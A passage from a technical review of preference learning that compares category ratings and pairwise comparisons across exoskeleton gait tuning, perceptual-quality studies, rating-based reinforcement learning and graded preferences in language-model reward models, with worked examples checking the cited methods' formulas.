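| Laboratory | 21 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Grass | 9 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

In all three stages, the robot got past the obstacles with the preferred setting. Cosner and colleagues describe the safety violations during learning in simulation as minor. The cautious setting that kept the simulated robot from its goal came from worst-case error estimates and had b = 0.485, almost ten times the highest value in the search range. Its failure is a good argument against worst-case tuning but is little evidence of how well the learning method works, because even a random search in this range could not have chosen such a large b.

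The final α is the highest value allowed, so the user might have preferred an even higher one. The change from one stage to the next is also hard to interpret, because the program carried its data over from simulation to the laboratory and then to grass, treating a setting's utility as the same in all three places. If a setting works well in simulation but badly on grass, the model must treat the conflicting answers as noise.

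### Adding one type of feedback at a time

ROIAL's simulations and the robot trials always used labels, so they can't show how much the labels contributed. Tucker and colleagues addressed this in their 2022 paper on POLAR, the toolbox that combines ROIAL, LineCoSpar and an older program. They simulated learning with different combinations of comparisons, suggestions and labels, with 50 runs per condition.

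In one set of simulations, the program used Thompson sampling to find the best behaviour on Hartmann-6, a test function of six variables. The researchers measured the gap in utility between the true best behaviour and the program's estimate of it. In another set, the program chose behaviours by expected information on Hartmann-3, and the researchers measured its error in predicting labels. In both sets, performance improved with each type of feedback added.

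The Hartmann-6 result is better evidence for labels than the Hartmann-3 result. Finding the best behaviour requires only the order of the utilities, which comparisons alone can reveal, so any gain from labels is a gain in speed. Predicting labels on Hartmann-3 also requires the level of the utilities, which comparisons can't determine, so labels were almost bound to help.

Each added type of feedback also meant more answers per trial, so the simulations show that a comparison plus a label is better than a comparison alone, but not that a label is better than a second comparison. Comparing feedback with and without the label is the relevant test for an exoskeleton, because the user has to walk with the gait anyway and a label takes only a few more seconds. POLAR also supports extra comparisons with as many earlier gaits as the user can reliably remember. Where the number of answers is the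 main constraint, a simulation that replaced the label with one of these comparisons would be a fairer test of labels.

As in the ROIAL simulations, the artificial users followed the program's own model of how people answer. None of these early studies repeated a human trial without labels to see whether the program learned less. If labels raised the share of new comparisons that the model predicts correctly from 70% to 80%, a trial with separate groups would need about 290 test comparisons per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. That is roughly 30 people per group with ten comparisons each. A design needing fewer people would collect both comparisons and labels from everyone and fit the model twice, with and without the labels, so that differences between people cancel out. ROIAL's three users would still be too few for a general conclusion.

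### Exoskeleton studies of 2025 and 2026

Some later exoskeleton researchers did not use category labels. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025), eight healthy people each made 12 comparisons. For each comparison, they walked for 20 seconds with one pattern of assistance, 5 seconds without assistance, and 20 seconds with another pattern. Each person therefore walked for nine minutes in total, not counting the time spent answering.

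Labels seemed unnecessary partly because Ramella and colleagues limited the peak assistance to between 5 and 8 newton-metres so that every pattern would be comfortable. This ruled out the kind of setting that ROIAL needs the label "very bad" to find. Limiting assistance in this way works for a device that gives a gentle push at the hip, but would be harder for Atalante, which controls the whole walking motion.

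After the 12 comparisons, the researchers tested each person's learned pattern against altered versions. Most people kept choosing the learned pattern, but the test failed for four of the eight when the change affected how quickly the assistance built up. Ramella and colleagues concluded that people notice this feature less when the timing and size of the peak suit them. Another possible cause is the model, in which utility is a weighted sum of the features, so it can represent "the later the better" but not a favourite value in the middle of the range. In either case, someone who found every pattern mildly annoying could have given the same answers.

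Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, also relied on comparisons alone. In each of 20 rounds, the user tried two settings of a hip exoskeleton with six adjustable parameters and chose the better one. The researchers report 90.7% accuracy in validating the preferred settings, and a metabolic rate 14.5% to 15.4% lower with the chosen assistance than when people walked without it. A physical measurement like this can show that a setting is useful and not just better than the other settings, but it measures effort and doesn't show whether the person would want to keep walking.

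*Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, September 2026) did keep labels, but changed how the model uses them. Nine healthy adults judged assistance at the ankle or elbow as "unacceptable", "ambiguous" or "acceptable", and compared each setting with the previous one. Six people took part in each experiment, and three of them did both. The model converts the labels into comparisons between settings with different labels, and has no thresholds for them.

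If the comparisons from such a conversion were unweighted, one careless label could distort dozens of them. Baek and colleagues limit this effect by dividing a total weight of 0.5 among the comparisons they derive from each label, while giving each direct comparison a weight of 1. With five settings, the five labels have a combined weight of at most 2.5, and the four direct comparisons have a combined weight of 4. Each label also appears in comparisons derived from other labels, so its total influence is roughly that of one direct comparison.

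The conversion discards the level of utility. If a user calls all five settings "acceptable", the labels produce no comparisons and the model learns nothing from them, whereas a threshold model would raise all five utilities. Baek and colleagues needed to know only which settings a person prefers at a given walking speed or load, so this loss mattered little to them. Their main question was whether answers at one speed help to predict preferences at another. With five settings per speed, sharing answers between speeds raised the correlation with a model fitted to all the ankle data from 0.644 to 0.720. Both figures come from models that use the labels, so they don't show what the labels contribute.

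The ankle experiment produced 1,818 labels and 1,800 direct comparisons, enough to fit the model with and without labels and test both versions on the remaining comparisons. Whenever a user preferred the setting with the lower label, the experimenters had them repeat the current label and the comparison until the two agreed, and the model used only the final answers. The labels therefore contain some information from the comparisons, which could make them look more useful than labels a person gives independently.

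## Are ratings noisier than comparisons? Studies up to 2026

In their robustness test, Li and colleagues made labels five times as noisy as comparisons, reasoning that a person must remember every earlier gait to label consistently. This is plausible, but they did not measure the ratio.

A rating (here, a category label with a number attached) can be worse than a comparison in three separate ways: it can contain more random error, take longer to give, or be biased in a consistent direction, as when a lenient judge scores everything a point too high. The noise scales c_o and c_p are meant to describe only the random error. Collecting more answers reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that all the answers share.

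Li and colleagues cite a study of web search to support the broader claim that preferences are often more reliable than numerical scores. In *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) used eye tracking to study how people choose among search results, and compared their clicks with manual relevance judgements. They concluded that clicks are informative but biased, which makes it hard to treat a click as an absolute judgement of relevance. Relative preferences inferred from clicks, however, were reasonably accurate on average. Because the study is about interpreting clicks, it can't show whether deliberate ratings are noisier than deliberate comparisons.

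In image-quality research, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, warn that even after careful training, people use a rating scale differently from one another, and the same person may use it differently on another day. Their example is LIVE, a popular collection of distorted images. Its creators collected ratings in seven sessions, each with one type of distortion, and then needed eight more experiments to align the seven scales. The shift between sessions was systematic, so more raters per session would not have fixed it. On random error, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk cite Shah and colleagues (2015) for the claim that comparisons are generally more sensitive and have lower measurement error than direct ratings.

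### The same people answering both questions

Wolfert and Kucherenko (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, tested ratings and comparisons on videos of a talking avatar. The avatar's gestures came from a full model, which used the sound and text of the speech, and from two reduced versions. An earlier study had found the version without sound slightly worse than the full model and the version without text much worse.

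Each participant judged ten pairs of videos, one showing the full model and the other a reduced version. They rated how human-like each video was on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "extremely". They also said which video in each pair was more human-like, or that the two were equal. Some participants rated first and others compared first. The 100 people who passed the attention checks submitted 2,200 evaluations, 200 of which contained those checks.

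People agreed with one another more when they compared items than when they rated them. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between the items, was 0.62 for ratings and 0.77 for comparisons, each averaged over 12 people. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 to 0.27. Under the standard formula for averages, about 25 people would have to rate the items to match the reliability of 12 people comparing them.

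Some of this gap is probably bias rather than random error. The researchers measured absolute agreement, which counts a lenient rater as disagreeing with a strict one even if both put the videos in the same order. Leniency cancels out in a comparison because it applies to both videos. A model with separate thresholds for each rater could therefore recover some of the reliability that the ratings seemed to lack.

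The results also allow a rough estimate of c_o/c_p. Converting from averages of 12 answers to single answers gives an error variance of about 7.4 · S for a rating and 3.6 · D for a comparison, where S is the variance of quality across videos and D is the variance of the quality gap across pairs. If the two videos in a pair are no more alike than any other two, D equals 2S and the noise scales are almost equal. The videos in each pair shared a sentence, so D was probably smaller, which would make ratings the noisier format. But ratings would be five times as noisy only if D were about a twelfth of S. The calculation is crude because it treats "left", "right" and "equal" as measurements of the gap, but a ratio of five looks too high for these videos.

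It is also unclear how far the result applies to exoskeletons. Wolfert and Kucherenko's participants could watch both videos side by side, but someone in an exoskeleton has to compare the current gait with a memory of the last one, which should make comparisons noisier.

Either format would have been enough to decide which model was better. Both showed that the full model had a larger advantage over the version without text than over the version without sound. But for individual videos, the rank correlation between the formats was only 0.46. Some of this mismatch would remain even without noise, because a video's comparison score depends on the video it was paired with.

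### Disagreement over language-model answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found much less consistency between ratings and comparisons. People rated answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, on a scale from 1 to 7. People also compared pairs of the same answers, independently of the ratings, and could call them equal. The researchers converted the ratings into preferences, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4, and checked whether these matched the direct comparisons. They did the same with judgements from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo.

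| Result for a pair | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format, preference in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues describe this as disagreement in about 60% of cases, but in most of those cases one format produced a tie. When both formats gave a preference, people's preferences agreed 66% of the time.

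This agreement is still low. Two unrelated sets of answers with the same proportions of ties and preferences would match 33% of the time. But people also disagree when they use the same format. When Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7%, counting a tie against a preference as half a match. Under the same rule, agreement between people's ratings and comparisons was 63.1%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first involves a majority vote, but they suggest that changing the format may add little to the disagreement between people.

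Random error alone can produce a match rate this low. For behaviours A and B from the earlier examples, the two labels put B higher 45% of the time and A higher 22% of the time, while a comparison favours B 83% of the time. If the errors are independent, the two formats give the same result only 41% of the time, even though both depend on the same utilities. A match rate of 40% therefore does not show that people value different things when they rate and when they compare.

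Bansal and colleagues think that people judge answers differently when comparing them than when rating them. They suggest that when two answers are close, an annotator who has to choose gives more weight to one quality, such as accuracy. They found that pairs where the ratings and comparisons disagreed were closer in perceived quality, and that annotators disagreed more about them, but random error would have the same effect. The annotators' written explanations are more specific, but they cover only a few cases and are inconsistent. According to the abstract, people gave denser answers higher ratings but preferred accuracy when comparing. In one of the paper's examples, however, the people comparing preferred the denser answer and the people rating penalised it.

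Having people both compare and rate the same pairs twice could show whether ratings are much noisier than comparisons or the format changes what people care about. If their comparisons matched their own earlier comparisons 80% of the time but agreed with their ratings only 40% of the time, either explanation would be possible until the ratings were also checked against a second round of ratings.

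The strongest evidence for a systematic difference comes from another experiment in the paper, in which Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and measured how often the chosen answer beat one from a reference model.

| How people judged the answers | Gain from the model trained on ratings | Gain from the model trained on comparisons |
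|---|---|---|
| By comparing them | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating them | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are in percentage points over an answer picked at random. The model trained on comparisons had twice as many judgements to learn from and a different loss function. These differences might explain why it did better when people compared answers, but not why its advantage disappeared when people rated them. That change might be due to chance. It was 6.6 points between the two rows, with a standard error of about 4 points if the four win rates were independent. The same pattern appeared with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, but GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training data.

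### Time and cost per answer

In the gesture study, people spent an average of 31 seconds on a page with two ratings, or about 16 seconds per rating, and 25 seconds on a page with one comparison. Wolfert and Kucherenko add that people could play both videos at once only on the comparison page, which may have saved time.

Which format is faster depends on how many things there are to judge. To establish which of two videos is better, 12 people making comparisons would need 5 minutes in total, while equally reliable ratings would need 25 people and about 13 minutes in total. But with ten systems, one person could rate a video from each in under 3 minutes, while comparing all 45 pairs would take about 19. Researchers can skip many of those pairs, and Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise skipping the ones with an obvious winner. Wolfert and Kucherenko recommend ratings for more than three systems.

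The saving also varies with the material. Wolfert and Kucherenko cite a 2018 study by Clark and colleagues in which people judged physical strength from photographs and completed the comparisons 67% faster than the ratings. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, Bansal and colleagues paid more for a comparison (about 1.3 cents) than for a rating (about 0.6 cents), because they asked for every comparison in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer shown first.

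### Ratings as points on a line

Image and video researchers often merge ratings from one experiment with comparisons from another into one quality scale. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* does this for 27,676 ratings and 571,215 comparisons of more than 4,000 images from four collections.

The method places a rating m at a · m + b on the quality scale, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation a · c · σ, where σ is the error in a person's impression of one image during a comparison. The researchers estimate a, b and c separately for each collection because one experiment may use a scale from 1 to 5 and another 0 to 100, and some raters are less consistent than others. Comparison noise is √2 · σ, so ratings are noisier than comparisons in a collection if a · c is greater than √2. The fitted values therefore directly measure what Li and colleagues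 had to assume.

Separate lines can remove differences between the rating scales only if something connects the collections. The researchers therefore had 20 people make 6,000 new comparisons, including pairs that combined items from different collections. On comparisons held out for testing, the merged scale's rank correlation with people's choices averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for an earlier method that aligned the collections using automatic quality measures.

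A straight line treats the categories as evenly spaced, which matters most near the ends of the scale. If the four labels in the running example are numbered from 1 to 4, the average label is 2.86 for A and 3.21 for B, a difference of 0.34. Two better behaviours with utilities 2.0 and 2.4 are as far apart in utility as A and B, but their average labels are 3.86 and 3.93, a difference of 0.07. The line would therefore estimate the second utility gap as about a fifth of the first. A threshold likelihood avoids this because it treats the top label as "at least this good".

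The researchers tried several curves and found that a straight line described their data well. A line is plausible for fine scales and for ratings averaged over many raters. It also needs only two parameters, whereas a 100-point scale would otherwise need 99 thresholds. The case for a line is much weaker with four categories, which need only three thresholds.

### A bias for each rater

*LEHA-CVQAD* collected about 1.8 million comparisons of compressed videos, but only between versions of the same source video. These comparisons couldn't show whether a compressed football match looked better than a compressed cartoon, so the study used ratings on a 21-point scale to compare quality across sources.

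They begin with a model in which rater k gives video i the rating

q_i + δ_k + ξ_ik,

where q_i is the video's quality, δ_k is the rater's personal bias and ξ_ik is random error. This corresponds to shifting all of one person's thresholds together. But the likelihood they go on to fit has no δ_k, so it treats leniency as fresh random error in every rating.

Suppose rater leniency and the random error in each rating both have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the same ten people rate two videos, their leniency cancels, and the difference between the average ratings has a standard error of 0.9 points. If ten different people rate each video, the standard error is 1.3 points. A likelihood without the leniency term δ_k treats these cases the same.

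The fitted likelihood also gives the ratings a lopsided error, because the researchers use the Gumbel distribution behind Bradley–Terry for single ratings too. The lopsidedness cancels in a comparison but not in a single rating, where the formula makes an error of two noise units upwards about 26 times as likely as an equally large one downwards. The paper gives no evidence that people err in this way, and they can't err upwards on the best videos because the scale ends at 20. A threshold model with a logistic link has symmetric errors and allows for the end of the scale.

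The ratings seem very consistent. When the researchers split the raters into two random halves, the two sets of average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.992. However, for each source, people rated only the original and the best, middle and worst compressed versions. Videos that differ this much in quality are easy to put in order, so the figure doesn't show how well people would rate more similar videos.

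### Ratings first, comparisons for the ties

In *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment*, 50 people rated 144 distorted images against the originals as "same", "slightly worse", "worse" or "much worse". Each person then compared up to 200 pairs of images in which they had rated both images "slightly worse" or both "worse". This produced 9,378 comparisons.

The researchers then convert the ratings into pairwise votes. Where two ratings tie, they use the person's direct choice if there is one. The conversion gives the ratings much more weight. The images came from eight scenes, and the 7,200 ratings imply about 62,000 votes between images of the same scene. Even after direct choices replace some of these votes, the votes from ratings outnumber the direct choices by more than five to one, although people gave fewer ratings than comparisons.

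The conversion also discards how far apart the categories are. An image rated "same" gets one vote over another image whether the other was rated "slightly worse" or "much worse". Replacing a tie with a preference loses information too. If someone rates two images "slightly worse" and then prefers the second, the converted data contain only the preference, while the joint threshold likelihood would keep both labels and the preference.

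The researchers tested the merged scale by predicting each person's comparisons from everyone else's answers. The average log-likelihood per comparison was −1.123 using ratings alone and −1.062 using both ratings and comparisons, and adding comparisons helped in all eight scenes. But both scores are worse than that of predicting 50% every time, which would be −0.693 with natural logarithms or −1 with base 2.

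The predicted probabilities must have been far too confident, probably because the model uses one noise scale for all votes, including those between images that the person had just failed to tell apart. A joint likelihood with a separate noise scale for comparisons, c_p, could account for this difficulty. If the researchers estimated c_p from the comparisons while keeping the quality scores fixed, the model would fit those comparisons at least as well as a coin flip, because a large enough c_p moves every prediction to 50%.

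## 2023–2025: rating categories in deep reinforcement learning

The Gaussian-process methods suit problems where a person judges a few dozen gaits, each described by a handful of parameters. A simulated robot that learns to move from scratch needs a reward at every step, for behaviour that a few parameters can't describe. Christiano and colleagues handled this by fitting a neural network to comparisons. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) fitted a network to category labels alone. They recalculated the thresholds between categories from how often the person used each label, rather than keeping them fixed.

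### From labels to a reward for every step

The person watches one short clip at a time and puts it in one of n classes, numbered from 0 (the worst) to n − 1. The program then trains the reward model as follows:

1. The network predicts a reward for each step of the clip from the robot's state and action.
2. The program adds up these rewards, giving later steps slightly less weight. The sum is the clip's return, which plays the part of the latent utility.
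3. It rescales the returns so that the lowest among the rated clips becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the rescaled return R.
4. It sorts the clips by R and places class boundaries B_0 = 0 ≤ B_1 ≤ … ≤ B_n = 1 so that each interval holds as many clips as the person put in that class. Each inner boundary lies halfway between two neighbouring clips.
5. It computes the probability of each class and adjusts the network to make the person's labels more probable.

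The probability of class i is

Q(i) = exp[−k(R − B_i)(R − B_(i+1))] / Σ_j exp[−k(R − B_j)(R − B_(j+1))],

where a larger k stands for a more consistent person. The loss is the cross-entropy, the sum of −ln Q(label) over all the rated clips.

### Ten clips and three classes

Suppose the network predicts returns of 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 15, 18 and 22 for ten clips. Rescaling subtracts 2 and divides by 20, which gives 0, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.65, 0.80 and 1. If the person labelled three clips "bad", four "neutral" and three "good", the first boundary lies between the third and fourth clips, at 0.20, and the second between the seventh and eighth, at 0.55. The labels affect the boundaries only through their counts, so the three clips in the "bad" interval may not be the three that the person called "bad", and the loss has to correct any mismatch.

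The clip at R = 0.30 is in the "neutral" interval. The product (R − B_i)(R − B_(i+1)) is 0.03 for "bad", −0.025 for "neutral" and 0.175 for "good". It is negative only for the interval that contains the clip, so the minus sign in the exponent makes "neutral" the most likely class.

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), which describes a platform for collecting human feedback, reprints the formula without the minus sign or k, and this version favours the wrong class.

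| Formula | Bad | Neutral | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, k = 10 | 0.337 | 0.584 | 0.079 |
| Original, k = 1 | 0.342 | 0.362 | 0.296 |
| Without the minus sign, k = 1 | 0.322 | 0.305 | 0.373 |

A program that followed the reprinted formula literally would learn rewards upside down, because each "good" label would push the clip's return down.

With k = 10, the loss for this clip is 0.54 if the person labelled it "neutral", 1.09 if "bad" and 2.54 if "good". *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) objects that cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes and so doesn't treat a rating of 3 as closer to 4 than to 1. This is true of an ordinary classifier but only partly applies here. The class probabilities reflect the order because they all depend on a single return, so a label two classes away usually gives a larger loss than a label one class away.

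### How this differs from the cumulative link model

Multiplying out the exponent gives a term −kR² for every class, which cancels when we divide one probability by another. For neighbouring classes, this leaves

log [Q(i + 1)/Q(i)] = k · (B_(i+2) − B_i) · (R − B_(i+1)).

The method is therefore an adjacent-category model, like the Rasch model, and neighbouring classes are equally likely at its boundaries. In the example, this differs little from the cumulative link model's rule. At R = 0.20 with k = 10, "bad" and "neutral" each have a probability of 0.485, and "good" has the remaining 0.030.

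The difference is larger for narrow classes. Suppose "neutral" covers only the range from 0.49 to 0.51. At the centre of that range, the formula with k = 10 gives "neutral" a probability of 0.34, whereas a cumulative link model with a logistic link and a noise scale of 0.1 gives it 0.05. Under White and colleagues' rule, a class that the person never used has zero width. With three classes, the formula still gives that class a probability of one third for a clip exactly on its boundary, whereas the cumulative model would give it zero.

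White and colleagues say that a class is most probable when the return is at the middle of its interval. This is true of the numerator of the formula but not always of the whole fraction. The probability of "good" keeps rising up to R = 1, as it does in a threshold model. In the ten-clip example, the probability of "neutral" peaks at R = 0.38 when k = 10, close to the interval's midpoint of 0.375. When k = 1, it peaks at R = 0.13, which is inside the "bad" interval.

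Rescaling makes the model sensitive to outliers. If the highest return in the example were 202 instead of 22, the other nine clips would be rescaled to between 0 and 0.08. The boundaries would move with them, to 0.02 and 0.055, but k would stay the same. The clip with an original return of 8 would then have probabilities of 0.358, 0.360 and 0.282, so the model would barely distinguish between the classes. With thresholds on an unscaled utility line, one extremely good clip would not change the other clips' probabilities.

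The boundaries also have no fixed meaning on the rescaled line. A clip with an original return of 15 is at 0.65 in the example, but it would be at 0 if every other clip in the batch were better. Converted back to the original scale, the boundaries are 6 and 13, and for a given network these values should stay roughly stable if the network orders the clips correctly and the person makes no errors. However, training can shift or stretch the original scale without affecting the loss, because the rescaling removes both changes. This does little harm when every episode has the same length, since adding a constant to every reward then changes no decision. But if a robot's episode ends when it falls, a positive constant rewards the robot for staying upright, regardless of what else it does.

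Matching the counts also introduces bias when labels are noisy. In the earlier example with thresholds at the quartiles of a standard normal prior, noise raised the share of each outer label from 25% to about 30%. Matching those counts would put the outer boundaries at ±0.52 instead of ±0.67, so the middle classes would be too narrow.

### Experiments with simulated and human raters

White and colleagues compared their method with learning from pairwise comparisons on several simulated robots.

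| Task | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1,000 answers, 10 runs | Software | Labels did better than comparisons with 5 or 6 classes |
| Quadruped, 2,000 answers, 10 runs | Software | Labels did better with 2 or 3 classes, and adding classes made them worse |
| Cheetah, 3 runs for each number of classes | One of the researchers | 3 to 7 classes did better than 2 or 8 (no comparisons) |
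| Cheetah and Swimmer, 7 people each | Non-experts | Labels with 2 classes did about as well as comparisons or better |
| Hopper backflip, 6 people | Non-experts | Both methods produced a backflip |

The software raters divided the range of true returns into equal parts, and the researchers suspect that these boundaries caused the decline on Quadruped. Both methods received the same number of answers in the tests, though each comparison covers two clips.

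In the study with non-experts, all 20 participants used each method for 30 minutes, in random order. They gave about 14.0 labels or 8.7 comparisons per minute, which is 4.3 seconds per label and 6.9 per comparison. Labelling both clips in a pair would therefore take longer than comparing them. In the questionnaires, participants found comparisons more demanding and frustrating than labels, but they liked the two methods equally.

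With only two classes, a label carries at most one bit, the same as a comparison, so this study could not test the main argument for multi-class labels. The only human evidence on the number of classes comes from one of the researchers, who knew what the experiment was about. In the Cheetah task, the agent trained on one participant's labels ended with a negative reward. White and colleagues also plotted results for the three best participants in each task. Labels did consistently better in those plots, but this is weak evidence because the participants were chosen by their results.

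### Tuning the method

Rose, White and colleagues (2025) varied the method's settings one at a time, using software raters, in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which they call a work in progress. They recommend k = 1, two hidden layers, an arctangent activation function and 5% dropout (switching off a random 5% of the network's units during training). On Cheetah with two classes, changing the activation function to arctangent raised the score from 130 to almost 300.

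These scores are hard to compare across tests. Walker with two classes and the original formula scored between 839 and 923 in the test that varied k, but between 407 and 614 in the test that varied dropout. Some other difference between the two tests must have affected the scores more than k or dropout did.

The good results with k = 1 are also odd. With two classes and a boundary at 0.5, this setting limits the model's confidence in any label to 62%, even though the software raters never made mistakes. It probably worked because k acts more as a training setting than as an estimate of the rater's noise. When k is small, the push on a clip's return is roughly 2k times the gap between the midpoint of the clip's class and the average midpoint of all the classes, and it hardly depends on the return's current value. Training then raises the returns of clips with high labels and lowers the returns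 of clips with low ones, which can produce a useful reward even if the predicted probabilities are far too cautious.

Rose and colleagues also tried a formula with the exponent −k(R − m_i)², where m_i is the midpoint of class i. The R² terms cancel here too. If all the classes are equally wide, the new formula gives the same probabilities as the old one. Otherwise, only the points where two classes are equally likely move. In the ten-clip example, "neutral" becomes more likely than "bad" at 0.2375 instead of at the boundary of 0.20. The new formula gave steadier results on Cheetah when the researchers made the software rater stricter or more lenient, but the best value of k varied from 0.1 to 5 between tasks.

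### Using the levels to train the policy

White and colleagues' program uses the labels only to train the reward model. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) also uses them to train the policy, the rule by which the robot chooses its actions. The method summarises the clips in each class below the top one by a normal distribution and pushes the policy's behaviour away from it. The push has a weight of 1 for the worst class and about half as much for each class above it.

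As printed, the policy update subtracts the divergence (a measure of how different two distributions are) from the quantity it maximizes, which would pull the policy towards the bad clips. The paper's definition of the divergence also reverses the usual sign of the term for the distance between the means. The two reversals cancel for that term but not for the rest of the divergence.

Wu and colleagues tested their method on six simulated tasks, using three to six classes, and it had the higher average score in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and class count. The largest gain, 226% on Quadruped with five classes, probably comes from a copying error, because the score of 742.05 ± 50.99 is identical to the one for Walker with four classes. Without that result, the method still scored higher in 21 of 23 combinations, but only three of the differences are more than twice their standard error.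 The consistent direction of the differences suggests a real benefit in simulation, though its size on any one task is uncertain.

### Ranks without boundaries

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, dropped the boundaries. At each training step, their method R4 takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and penalises the mean squared difference between the clips' ranks and their classes. If clips from classes 1, 2 and 0 get ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. R4 uses a smooth approximation to the ranks so that it can train the network by gradient descent.

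They prove that, if the person makes no errors, R4's loss is lowest for exactly those reward functions that rank every clip above all clips from lower classes. The person's true reward function is always one of these. It need not minimize White and colleagues' loss, which is lower for some returns within a class than for others. Nor need it minimize the loss of a cumulative link model with a positive noise scale, because a "neutral" label is most probable for returns near the middle of its interval. The result is therefore little evidence about which method is best for people who do make errors. R4 also drops the thresholds, so its reward model does not estimate how far a clip is from being "good".

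With software raters, R4 learned significantly faster than White and colleagues' method and three comparison-based methods on three of six tasks, and reached higher final returns on four. In a study with eight people, each gave 100 ratings on one or both of two tasks and could choose the number of classes. They used between 4 and 12. R4 learned faster than White and colleagues' method from the same ratings and reached higher final returns on both tasks.

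Some participants put only one clip in a class. R4 takes a clip from every class at each step, so a mistaken label on that clip would affect all of training. The study collected no comparisons from people, so it provides evidence that one way of using labels is better than another, but not that labels are better than comparisons.

### Ratings and comparisons together

White and colleagues suggest using labels first, to learn quickly about overall quality, and then comparisons, to separate clips within a class. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, combined labels and comparisons with four other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations and corrections. Software produced all the feedback, for 10,000 clips or groups of similar steps in each of ten simulated tasks.

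Metz and colleagues treated ratings from 1 to 10 as plain numbers and fitted them by squared error. They fitted comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. Treating the ratings as evenly spaced did no harm, because the software had generated them by dividing the true returns into ten equal intervals. Each kind of feedback had its own reward model, so the ratings and comparisons never shared a likelihood. Metz and colleagues then averaged the models' predictions, either equally or with more weight on the more certain ones.

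Averaging all six models matched the best single type of feedback on HalfCheetah but did no better than the average single type on Walker2d. Metz and colleagues report that in an earlier HalfCheetah trial, with feedback on single steps, every pair of feedback types that excluded corrections did better than either type alone. That would include ratings with comparisons, though they give no separate figure for this pair. They also found that other types of feedback often matched or surpassed comparisons, but because the answers were simulated, the results can't show which type people give more reliably.

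*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) had already described the alternative, in which answers of every type update a single belief about the reward. The earlier example of behaviours A and B shows how equal averaging can reduce precision. With 100 labels of each behaviour, the standard error of their difference in utility was 0.132, and with 100 comparisons it was 0.067. Averaging the two estimates equally gives a standard error of 0.074, which is worse than using the comparisons alone. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its standard error gives 0.063, and the joint likelihood gives 0.060. Most of the loss in this example comes from the equal weights, and separate models for each kind of feedback can do nearly as well as the joint likelihood if their uncertainty estimates are accurate. Metz and colleagues name poorly calibrated uncertainty as a possible weakness of their weighting.

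## 2023–2026: graded comparisons in language-model reward models

Metz and colleagues kept ratings and comparisons in separate reward models. Developers of language models often instead ask for graded comparisons of two answers to the same prompt, with labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". The reward model is a neural network that gives each answer a number f, and the thresholds divide the possible values of the gap d = f(B) − f(A) into ranges, one for each label. All the methods below fix the noise scale c_p at 1.

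According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers most commonly keep only which answer won and discard how strongly annotators preferred it. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give the example of Llama 3, a language model from Meta. Its developers collected four levels of preference, then treated the two strongest as the same and discarded all pairs with the other two.

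### Margins, weights and soft labels

Meta's developers had used the strength in an earlier model, which they describe in *Llama 2* (2023). When the annotator prefers B, their loss is

−ln g(d − m),

where g is the logistic function and the margin m is larger for stronger preferences. With m = 0 this is the Bradley–Terry loss. With m = 3, the gap has to be three units larger to bring the loss equally low.

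In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues instead multiplied the Bradley–Terry loss by a weight, so a strong preference counts as several weak ones. A third method replaces the answer "B won" with a soft label p, such as 0.75, and uses the loss −p · ln g(d) − (1 − p) · ln g(−d). *Beyond Binary Preferences*, by Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, attributes this method to a 2024 paper on Apple's language models and lists typical settings for all three methods.

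| Label | Margin | Weight | Soft label | Gap with the lowest soft-label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | – | 0.65 | 0.62 |

A soft label sets a target for the reward gap, so for "significantly better", a gap of 5 gives a higher loss than the target of 2.94. With margins or weights, a larger gap always lowers the loss.

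Weights can have little effect. Suppose ten people compare the same two answers, and seven prefer B. The weighted loss is lowest at d = ln(7/3) = 0.85 whether all ten said "slightly better" or all ten said "significantly better". The weights matter only when the two sides report different strengths of preference, or when the network can't fit every pair and fits some at the expense of others.

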